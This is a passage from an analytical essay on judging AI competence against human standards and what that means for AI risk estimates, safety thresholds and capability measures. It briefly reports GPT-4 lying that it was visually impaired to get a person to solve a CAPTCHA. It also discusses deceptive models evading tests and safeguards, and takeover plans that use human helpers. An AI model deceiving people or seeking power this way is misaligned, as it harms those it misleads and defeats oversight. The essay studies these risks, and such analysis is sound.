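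Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as AI has a different architecture from ours. This is less convincing. A different architecture is a reason to expect AI's abilities to be in different proportions from ours, but a system could be twice as good as the best people at counting objects and a thousand times as good at algebra. People would then have no advantage in either, even though the system's profile was extremely jagged. AI has already overtaken people on some visual tasks without becoming more like a brain. Schneider leaves the question open, suggesting that AI might always be poor at reasoning about consciousness, emotions or morality, or that some future combination of methods might leave it with no deficits.

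### Could it repair its own gaps?

Good's argument suggests that the gaps wouldn't last. If an AI were superb at designing AI, it could find out why it miscounts objects and build a successor that doesn't. Bostrom makes a similar point about his three forms of superintelligence. A fast mind, a large group of minds and a very clever mind would each be better at some tasks, but any of them could eventually build the other two. *Superintelligence 5* describes them as having different "direct reach" but the same "indirect reach".

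The argument works best for weaknesses that human engineers could also fix given time, and less well for those nobody has noticed, since an AI can't set out to correct a mistake it doesn't know it makes. New attackers still beat the Go program KataGo in many games after nine rounds of repairs. Human researchers ran those repairs, and a superintelligence might do much better. But it would still need outside information for some repairs, such as whom to phone at a particular university. And if it were weak at AI research itself, it might never be able to start the repairs.

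A system that lacks a skill may not need to acquire it if it can get the same result another way. Schneider mentions a case in which GPT-4 lacked the skill to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, and got a person to solve it by saying it was visually impaired.

### Is "smarter than a genius" the wrong idea?

Three critics reject the genius picture altogether, each for a different reason.

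Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. This is a fair objection to ranking a savant system against a person, because the ranking depends on how much weight each skill gets. But a system that was better than people at every task that matters would rank higher under any weighting. Kelly also argued that thinking can't replace experiments. The drug example supports this, though doubling the speed of medical progress would still be an enormous change.

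François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, denies that human intelligence is fully general. Yampolskiy quotes a 2019 paper in which Chollet says that people are good at finding a short route through a set of points. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than a trivial rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. A genius is therefore the best example of a specialised kind of mind and doesn't show what all minds could do. Chollet also accepts that people may build systems with broader abilities than ours.

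In a 2017 essay Chollet added that most people with exceptional IQs achieve nothing exceptional, because success depends on circumstances and on the tools and knowledge a civilisation provides. Yudkowsky would call this another comparison between giants. Chollet's argument is also a weaker objection to a country of AI geniuses than to a lone one, since millions of copies could start with most of what people have written and build their own tools and institutions.

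Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI need not be an individual. It could be a large collection of services, each doing a limited job such as translating a document or designing a chip, and companies could automate AI research this way too. So superhuman ability doesn't require a single agent with its own plans. Critics usually reply that customers will want an AI that can take on a whole project without supervision. Developers have also found it practical to train one general model for many jobs, which looks more like Amodei's genius than Drexler's services. But companies still run that model as many separate copies on limited tasks, so Drexler's description fits how people use AI better than how developers build it.

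### The schemer and the professor

People who imagine a superintelligence as a genius tend to picture one of two characters. The first is a schemer with human ambitions, like HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer in the film *2001*. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Existential risk from AI*, objects that such fears "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". People who want power are often clever, but their desire for it doesn't come from their intelligence.

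Pinker's objection works against HAL, but not against the main argument for expecting AI to seek power, which doesn't depend on ambition. Money, computers and influence help with almost any goal, so training an AI to pursue many different goals could teach it to seek these resources. Amodei considers this plausible but far from proved. He objects that it assumes an AI with a single, fixed goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from their training text. That could also be dangerous, because some of the text is science fiction about machines that rebel, and a model might come to behave like one of them.

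Picturing AI as a schemer can make it look more dangerous than it is, because a takeover would require many different skills. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each needing a different ability. An all-round genius with a 90% chance at each step would succeed about 35% of the time. A savant system with a 99% chance at nine steps and a 10% chance at the other would succeed only about 9% of the time. But if the savant system could get a person or another AI to do its weak step, and that helper had a 90% chance of success, the plan would succeed about 82% of the time.

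This is why Schneider worries about groups of systems. She told the interviewer Eric Markowitz that the real risk is "a web of systems interacting", and that superintelligence will come from savant-like systems that link together. She offers little evidence that they are likely to collude, but she is right to look at groups, because testing each system by itself could miss what they can do together. Turing's idea of cutting the power would also be much harder to apply to copies in several countries than to one machine in one building.

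The second character is the harmless professor. Most governments are not run by their countries' best mathematicians. Skill in mathematics isn't enough to gain power, so a record score on a mathematics exam is poor evidence that an AI could take over. But it doesn't follow that there is little to fear from a very clever machine. A professor has one body and a limited number of hours, and may have no interest in politics. The first two limits don't apply to an AI with a million copies, and nobody can assume that it would have no interest in power.

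Neither character would lead anyone to expect that mediocre work can do harm in large quantities. If a million copies of an inept AI swindler each wrote to 100 strangers a day, and only one stranger in 10,000 fell for it, they would find 10,000 victims a day. A human with the same success rate would find one every 100 days and probably give up. Amodei raises a related possibility, that the AIs might be obedient, "a country of mercenaries" available to terrorists as well as to everyone else, in which case the ambition would come entirely from people.

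Picturing a superintelligent AI as a human genius also distracts from systems with one extreme skill. As Yampolskiy argues, an AI can be dangerous without being general, as long as it is better than people in a few strategic fields. A program that could break into almost any computer would be a serious threat even if it couldn't hold a conversation or count coffee mugs. Someone who saw it fail at those tasks might well conclude that it was harmless.

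## Does the human comparison make AI look more dangerous or less?

The human comparison can make AI look more or less dangerous, depending on which abilities people notice. Silly mistakes can make a system look harmless even though it has one dangerous skill, and excellent exam results can make it look capable of practical work that it can't do. Both errors can distort estimates of AI risk, which depend heavily on judgments of what AI can do.

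### How much do risk estimates depend on competence?

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its own models, including misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

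METR's main reason for calling the risk low would disappear if the models were more capable than it believed. Anthropic's argument also depends on how competent its models are. The first of the eight claims in its *Risk Report* (2026) is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the report lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes. In an earlier assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied partly on a judgment that the model wasn't good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence about it.

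If assessors misjudge a model's competence, they also misjudge its risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe requires three things: a model with harmful goals (a 10% chance), enough skill to act on them (2%) and a failure of the safeguards (50%). Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.1%. If the assessors underestimated the model's skill and the second figure should be 20%, the risk is 1%.

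The error could be larger if the skill they underestimated was deception, because a deceptive model could pass tests of its goals and avoid detection by the safeguards. Assessors who knew this would trust those tests and safeguards less. If they raised the chance of harmful goals to 30% and the chance that the safeguards fail to 80%, their risk estimate would rise to 4.8%, which is 48 times the original.

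Judging competence has also become harder because the best models now do so well on many tests that the scores no longer show their limits. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from early 2026, examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff because its tests of autonomy were saturated. METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion. People who work with a model every day know its habits well, but they may also judge it as they would a colleague and so give too much weight to mistakes that no colleague would make.

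Harder tests helped only partly. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5* (METR, 2026) describes giving the model 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but the tasks were not hard enough to show the limits of its abilities.

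In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen a great deal of confidential evidence by then, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure what to make of it.

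### Finding flaws in codes

The clearest case of a system with ordinary weaknesses and a skill that could do great harm comes from cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that Claude Mythos Preview found on HAWK, a method for producing digital signatures. These signatures let a computer check who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. The model took about 60 hours to find, develop and verify the attack, which cost roughly $100,000.

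HAWK's security depends on how hard it is to solve a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice, but didn't know whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found. Mythos Preview found one, which cut the expected number of steps needed to recover the secret key for a small version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but users would need keys twice as long for the same security, which removed much of HAWK's appeal.

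Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack put no one's data at risk. But Anthropic warned in July that many ciphers protecting modern systems have received less scrutiny than they deserve, and might have weaknesses that language models will soon be able to find. It suggested that researchers consider how to react if a model found a flaw with immediate real-world effects, and thought this would need input from academia, government and industry.

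Mythos Preview's behaviour would have given a human colleague little reason to expect such results. In a second project, Anthropic asked it to improve the best attacks on weakened versions of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. At first it insisted that this was impossible. A researcher replied with a few short, misspelled messages telling it to look for something new and worth publishing. Three days after the last message, it had the central idea for an attack that is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best on a version with seven of the cipher's ten rounds. The attack is still far too slow to use, and the full cipher is unaffected.

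Similarly, two copies of Mythos Preview worked on the main idea behind the HAWK attack, and one rejected it too early. It would have been badly wrong to conclude from this that the model wasn't ready for the problem, though a supervisor might reasonably conclude that about a junior researcher who gave up in the same way.

A judgment based on past performance would also have been wrong. Anthropic says that a year earlier, language models couldn't break even the most basic ciphers. Anyone who tested them then and concluded that cryptography was safe from AI would have been right about those models but had little time to prepare for the models that followed.

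### Exam answers and laboratory work

Biology provides a case in which comparing AI to humans made it look more dangerous than it was. Language models do well on difficult biology exams, and a person who does well on them has usually spent years in laboratories. People could reasonably expect a model to be able to guide a beginner through laboratory work at any hour, including work on dangerous viruses.

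In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models from mid-2025 or only the internet. The novices attempted a core set of tasks that virologists perform. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the set, compared with 6.6% of those without it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

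This is good evidence that access to an AI with strong exam results did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but weaker evidence that the AI made no difference at all. Only nine people completed the set, so a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of those differences was statistically significant.

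The models in the trial were more than a year old by late 2026, and the trial can't rule out that newer ones are more helpful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reprints a statement by Dario Amodei that Anthropic had seen "concerning results" in trials of how much its models help with biology. Amodei added that the company had detected and blocked possible attempts to use them for biological weapons. He was defending Anthropic's safety record, and a general statement is weaker evidence than a published trial.

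The trial also tested beginners working with an AI, and they can fail even if the AI can give the right answer. A beginner may not notice that a sample looks wrong, or may notice but not think to mention it. An experienced biologist would need less help and might get more from the same model. So the result doesn't show how dangerous the models would have been if someone with laboratory training had used them.

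### Do gaps make an AI safer?

Morris and colleagues, who proposed the jaggedness index, give two opposing arguments. The first is that an AI with large gaps in its abilities may be a specialist that can't carry out a complicated plan without people. People would then have many chances to supervise it, and it would be less likely to escape their control than an AI that was good at everything.

An AI with great skill in science or programming but little grasp of its situation could cause accidents by pursuing a narrowly defined goal without anticipating the consequences. Morris and colleagues call this the "Golem Problem", after the clay giant of Jewish legend that carries out orders literally. They add that such a system could make misuse more likely.

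A model that scores well on tests of common sense could still cause such accidents. It might correctly identify an action as harmful when asked, but still take that action while pursuing a goal.

Both arguments can be right because they concern different kinds of harm. Dependence on people may make it harder for an AI to take over by itself, but it doesn't prevent accidents with the tools the AI already has. It also offers little protection against misuse, since the person misusing the AI can provide the help it needs.

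#### One weak step

The dependence argument works only as long as nobody makes up for what the AI lacks, as the example of the savant system and its helper showed in the previous section. A helper is not the only way to close a gap, though. Suppose a harmful plan has six steps, all of which must succeed, and the AI has a 99% chance at each of five and a 10% chance at the other. Its chance of success is:

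0.99⁵ × 0.10 = 9.5%

The table shows how this changes if something improves the weak step:

| How the weak step gets done | Chance at that step | Chance for the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| The AI tries once | 10% | 9.5% |
| A better model tries once | 50% | 48% |
| A skilled person does it | 90% | 86% |
| The AI can try up to 22 times | 90% | 86% |

Making the AI perfect at the five steps it already does well would raise the total only from 9.5% to 10%. A company that tracked only those skills would see almost no change in the danger, while an improvement in a skill that seemed harmless could multiply it. So when models stop making a silly mistake, people may gain a more reliable tool but lose a safeguard.

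Morris and colleagues make a similar point about the general level of a model's abilities. Planning an attack with a biological weapon requires reasoning, specialised knowledge and often programming. A rise in a model's lowest level of performance across many tasks may therefore be an early warning that it can combine its skills, even before any single score becomes alarming. Their argument is less useful for cryptography, where most of the work is within one field and a single exceptional skill may be enough.

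The result also depends on who fills the gap. If a novice also has only a 10% chance of completing the weak step, the plan's chance of success stays at 9.5%. This may be roughly what happened in the biology trial, where beginners had to supply the missing laboratory skill. A trained technician could have made a much bigger difference. In the AES project, by contrast, the AI lacked persistence, which a researcher who was not an expert in cryptography could supply in a few sentences.

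Repeated attempts can replace a helper only if each failure sets the attacker back little and is easy to recognise. The HAWK attack met both conditions, since anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered a key. Nobody can run the AES attack in practice. Mythos Preview developed it in a week, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Laboratory experiments can take weeks to fail, and a failed attempt to deceive someone may alert the victim. Gaps in an AI's abilities therefore protect people better in some fields than in others.

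Toner tentatively suggests that combinations of people and AI may remain important for quite a long time, with people compensating for what AI does badly. She thinks this would probably be a good sign for AI control, an approach that uses monitoring and restrictions to contain an AI that may not be trustworthy. That is reasonable if those people want to contain the AI. But people who compensate for an AI's weaknesses to get more work out of it also remove limits on what it can do.

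### Thresholds that refer to people

AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds of ability that would require stronger precautions, and many of these thresholds refer to people with a particular level of skill. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons, and another for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also included a threshold for helping novices create known biological threats. Another, for AI research, covered models that had the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

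These definitions have since changed, and Anthropic's August 2026 report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. But the reasons for referring to people still apply. Officials have some idea of how much harm a trained biologist could do, while they can learn very little from a benchmark score of 74%. AI help for novices is also a sensible concern, because novices far outnumber experts.

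A threshold based on novices can miss what a model does for people with more training. The person who supervised the HAWK project had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices. A trial with beginners might have found no benefit, and a trial with lattice specialists might have underestimated how much expertise the model could replace. Companies can reduce this problem by setting separate thresholds for different groups, but they also need to test people whose training falls between novice and specialist.

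The threshold for replacing a researcher has a different weakness, because a job is a bundle of skills. Suppose 80% of the work in an AI laboratory is engineering. An AI does that part ten times as fast as people, but can't do the remaining 20% at all. The time a project takes falls to:

0.20 + 0.80/10 = 0.28 of what it was

If an AI made engineering ten times as fast, and engineering were 80% of the work in AI research, the research would go about 3.6 times as fast, even if the AI couldn't do a junior researcher's whole job. Morris and colleagues raise the possibility of such a speedup, citing earlier work which found that engineering is a major bottleneck in AI research. They note that the gain depends on whether the AI's strengths match the bottlenecks. If engineering were only 20% of the work, the same AI would speed up research by about 22%.

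OpenAI's comparison with an assistant avoids part of this problem because it is about the effect on researchers' work, so a model can reach the threshold without replacing anyone. But someone still has to estimate how much a mid-career engineer would have contributed, which is difficult if the AI writes code much faster than any engineer but misreads instructions that an engineer would understand.

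Some thresholds don't refer to a type of person. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused parts of its Astra model's development after the model crossed a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model could reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human intervention. Such a threshold can catch a dangerous skill in one field even if the model does badly in others.

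But the condition about human intervention could exclude a system that needs very little help. Mythos Preview found its AES attack only after a researcher had told it several times not to give up. A strict assessor might decide that the model couldn't have done the work alone, although almost anyone could have sent those messages.

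## What can be used to measure AI competence instead?

For someone deciding whether to use an AI for a particular job, the best measure is usually how often it does that job correctly. Other measures are better for finding gaps, following progress or predicting how an AI will do at something new. But they rely more on human standards, such as a list of human abilities, the time a task takes people or a human scale of difficulty, and each can mislead where AI differs from people in that respect.

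### Scores on human abilities

One approach keeps the human list of abilities without assuming that an AI strong in one will be strong in the others. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They start from a theory that builds on Carroll's hierarchy of human abilities, choose ten broad abilities and give each one 10 points out of 100. Each broad ability covers several narrower ones, with example tasks that anyone can try on an AI. To test vision, a tester might ask it to count the people in a picture.

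| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

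The totals depend heavily on the weights. GPT-5 would score 90% if only the first four abilities counted, and 35% if only the other six did. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and that the total can mislead, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. An AI could score 90% with no long-term memory at all, which they compare to amnesia. Such a total would hide a deficit like that of H.M., who had an IQ of 112 but couldn't remember his lunch.

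*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises two further objections. Psychologists developed the underlying theory without AI in mind, but Hendrycks and colleagues chose how to adapt the tests to machines and how to weight them, and those choices affect the result. The definition also leaves out the ability to act autonomously and doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough.

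Whether an AI needs to have an ability in the human way is also debatable. Developers often make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by giving it a very long text to work from, such as all the code in a project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "contortion" that hides the weakness, and argue that it is expensive and fails on work that builds up over days or weeks. A person with amnesia can make up for memory loss in a similar way by keeping a notebook. Someone studying that person's memory would ignore the notebook, but an employer might care only whether the work gets done.

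Carroll's categories can miss skills that nearly everyone has, because they come from differences between people. Hendrycks and colleagues partly correct for this by adding questions about common sense, such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete.

Google DeepMind proposed a similar framework in March 2026 with a different list of abilities. The ADeLe team, whose own method is described below, considers it better grounded than Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but objects that neither has general scales of difficulty, so neither can predict well how a model will do on a new task. That criticism is fair, but the frameworks are more useful when testers use them as checklists, because they include abilities such as memory that exam questions would never test.

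### How long the task would take a person

METR measures tasks by how long they take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and compared these times with AI models' results. A model's *time horizon* is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

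The calculation resembles the formula for scoring exams. The logarithm of the human time serves as the task's difficulty, and the logarithm of the horizon as the model's ability:

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−slope × (log horizon − log human time)))

METR finds the horizon and slope that best fit each model's successes and failures. A model with a horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of human time would complete about 92% of 15-minute tasks, 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks. A user who needs 80% success could give it tasks no longer than about 48 minutes.

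In November 2026 METR reported that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. METR found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth in a year. Its older estimate, a doubling every seven months according to *METR Time Horizons*, would give just over threefold growth.

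A horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that a model works for 27 hours, or that it can do any job that takes a person that long. The horizon also depends on whom METR timed. Gregory Lewis reports in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (August 2026) that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it recruited on tasks that came from maintaining METR's code. If METR had used its own engineers' times for such tasks, the same AI would have had a horizon about a tenth as long.

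The main objection is that the time a task takes a person may not match how hard it is for an AI. For example, a calculator that can display 12 digits always multiplies two six-digit numbers correctly, which takes a person 36 small multiplications by hand. Multiplying a 12-digit number by 9 takes a person only 12 small multiplications, but the calculator usually fails because the answer has 13 digits and doesn't fit on the display. The calculator's success depends on the length of the answer and not on how long the task takes a person, so it has no meaningful time horizon for multiplication.

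In METR's tests, language models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer, and the curve fits their results fairly well. This pattern might not hold for other kinds of work.

Another problem with the curve is that failing easy tasks can raise an AI's horizon, even though the same failures would make a person look less competent. According to Lewis, changing the results for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeds at every short task it had failed lowers its horizon by about 25%. Those failures had made the best-fitting curve shallower, and a shallower curve takes longer to drop to 50%.

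Time horizons are useful for tracking progress on one broad kind of work, because testers can add longer tasks as models improve. They are much less useful for deciding whether to trust a model with a particular 20-minute task.

### Rating what each task demands

A third method, ADeLe, measures difficulty on 18 scales instead of only by the time a person would need. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) rate each question from 0 to 5 on how much it requires abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of natural science. Two of the scales cover how unusual the question is and how long it would take a person. A separate measure records how hard the answer would be to guess.

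The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, following written descriptions of each level. Its ratings scored 0.86 against a consensus among human raters, on an index of agreement where 0.7 generally counts as good.

Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models. For example, to estimate a model's logical reasoning, they used only questions that demanded at least as much logical reasoning as any other ability. The model's ability is the level of logical reasoning demanded at which it gets half of those questions right.

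#### One problem, step by step

Hendrycks and colleagues include a problem about Janet, who has 32 pens and buys six bags of nine and two bags of six. She ends up with 98. Suppose the problem gets the ratings that Zhou and colleagues give for a typical school word problem, and that the model attempting it is one of the smaller DeepSeek models they tested:

| | The problem demands | The model's ability |
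|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 4.5 |
| Logical reasoning | 1 | 4.3 |
| Inductive reasoning | 0 | 4.2 |

The model's abilities are well above what such word problems demand, so it should succeed, and it got 90.5% of them right. Hard Olympiad-style problems are rated around 4, and sometimes 5, which is close to the model's limits, and it got only 13.3% of those right. If its quantitative reasoning fell from 4.5 to 3, it would still do almost as well on the word problems, but if it fell to 1, it would do much worse.

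The profile can also explain results that would be puzzling given only a single score. The model did slightly worse on a set of science questions (59.1%) than on some easier Olympiad-style problems (61.8%). The science questions demanded less reasoning but a lot of scientific knowledge.

#### How good are the predictions?

To turn the ratings into a probability of success, Zhou and colleagues trained a small prediction program for each model on the questions it had already answered. They tested how well the program could tell future successes from failures. Given one question that the model will get right and one that it will get wrong, a perfect program always gives the first a higher chance of success and scores 1. Guessing scores 0.5. They compared it with a language model that they had trained to predict success from the text of the question:

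| What the program has to predict | From the demand ratings | From the text |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings are most useful for the least familiar questions, where users also most need a prediction. Even there, the program ranks a pair of such questions wrongly about a quarter of the time.

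Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports an accuracy of about 88% in predicting how models such as GPT-4o will perform. This is probably GPT-4o's ranking score of 0.88 on familiar tasks, not the share of predictions that came true. The difference matters because OpenAI's o1 got 84% of the questions right, so someone could predict its results with 84% accuracy by always predicting success, without knowing which questions it was likely to fail.

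#### How human are the scales?

ADeLe rests on fewer assumptions about people than the approach of Hendrycks and colleagues. Its designers left out working memory and processing speed because they thought these reveal little about machines, and they did not assume that the abilities are correlated. But the levels on each scale are still based on how hard questions are for people. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) explain that with each step up, roughly a tenth as many people could answer the question. About one person in ten can answer a question at level 2, and about one in 1,000 at level 4.

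ADeLe is therefore a form of human projection, but it treats each ability separately. Its results fit the earlier suggestion that human difficulty is a better guide to AI within one kind of task than across kinds. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o's ratings partly reflect what is hard for language models.

The method can also miss failures that have no human counterpart. A question about the number of r's in "strawberry" would presumably get low ratings on every scale, so no one could tell from the ratings that a model might fail it. ADeLe covers only text so far, while most of the failures in Google's exam of easy questions involved pictures. And it has few questions at the highest level, so it needs harder ones to find the limits of the best current models.

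For now, ADeLe is most useful for working out why a model fails and for choosing between models before trying them on a new kind of task. It can also show what a benchmark measures. For example, one test of medical calculation turned out to depend mostly on finding the relevant details in a long text.

### Is every step the same size?

Someone who gets six out of ten on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but not necessarily 50% better. Lewis argues that every measure of AI capability has this problem. The measures can usually rank models, but they can't show how far apart the models are. A thermometer can show how far apart two temperatures are, because every degree is the same size.

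To work like a thermometer, a capability score would have to measure something exactly, and that thing would have to be almost identical to what people care about. A stopwatch measures a footballer's sprint time exactly, but a footballer who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football.

The same increase in time horizon can look like a huge advance or a modest one, depending on how minutes are assumed to relate to capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability rose in proportion to minutes, the 426-minute gain between these two versions would be a bigger advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. If each doubling of the horizon added the same amount of capability, the advance would be only about 1.3 doublings.

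Lewis prefers the second reading. He suggests that human working time grows exponentially as a task gets harder, so a steadily improving AI would have an exponentially growing horizon. But the data fit both readings equally well, and he doesn't claim that either scale measures true capability. The same problem affects the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose intervals depend on an assumed formula, and the jaggedness index, which adds and subtracts human standard deviations.

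Zhou and colleagues designed their scales so that a demand of 4 would be twice a demand of 2. But the size of each step depends on a choice about how difficulty is counted. On their scales, going from questions that one person in ten can answer to questions that one in 100 can answer is as big a step as going from one in 100 to one in 1,000. On a bell-curve scale like the one for IQ, the first step would be about 1.05 standard deviations and the second about 0.76. The test results don't show which scale is right for an AI.

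This undermines claims that AI has become "twice as capable" or that progress in general is speeding up, but many practical questions can be answered without a scale that has equal steps. To choose between two models, a user only needs to know which is better at the task. A company can ask whether a model succeeds often enough to use. METR's claim that a model completes half of the tasks that take skilled people 27 hours is meaningful without a defined unit of capability.

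Lewis recommends replacing general questions about capability with specific ones. For example, to judge whether AI is a serious cybersecurity risk, someone could look at the number of incidents and the price of insurance. Both figures also depend on factors other than AI, but they measure things people already care about.

### Testing the job itself

Testing a model directly on the tasks it will face requires the fewest assumptions about people. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that evaluators should measure how broadly and reliably a model performs instead of trying to measure its intelligence. They found that users did not necessarily prefer the models that scored higher on Chollet's ARC puzzles. Their basic measure is a model's average performance across the tasks it will face, with common tasks counting for more. A company would use the tasks in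 its own work.

An average may still not show what kind of mistakes a model makes. Dhar and colleagues also want to see how success changes with difficulty, because one model might fail only trivial tasks and another only the hardest. This requires choosing between difficulty for people and difficulty for models. A company could avoid that choice by sorting tasks by how much harm a mistake would do, since a wrong figure in a contract matters more than an awkward sentence in an email, regardless of which is harder to get right.

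Measuring reliability takes more trials than most people expect. A model that fails 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 20 tasks in a row right. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 successes in a row on randomly chosen tasks.

Repeating the same tasks also helps. Suppose two models each get 90% of a company's tasks right on a single try. Model A has a 90% chance of success at every task, while Model B always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth. If each model tries every task five times, A will get all five tries right on about 59% of tasks and B on 90%.

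If A's mistakes are independent, the company can run A five times and take the most common answer, which will be right about 99% of the time. Running B repeatedly doesn't help, but the company can learn which tasks B fails and give those to a person.

Direct tests can also contradict the indirect measures. Lewis notes that while time horizons rose from about one hour to about five, METR's studies of software developers found productivity effects ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain. Those studies have many limitations, but a company that bought an AI because of its time horizon could have gained less productivity than it expected.

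People still have to decide what counts as a good result in these tests, and comparing the AI with the people who now do the job shows whether it would be an improvement. Waymo, for example, compares its cars' injury crashes with those of human drivers, which doesn't require the cars to see or think as drivers do.

However, a direct test covers only the conditions it is run in, as Waymo's trouble with the freeway closure and KataGo's losses to ring attacks showed. If someone has a reason to look for an AI's weak points, testers need to look for them too.

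Some uses of AI are too dangerous to test directly. Assessors can't let people try to release a virus to measure how much an AI helps them, so they have to test harmless parts of the task and then judge whether someone could put the parts together.
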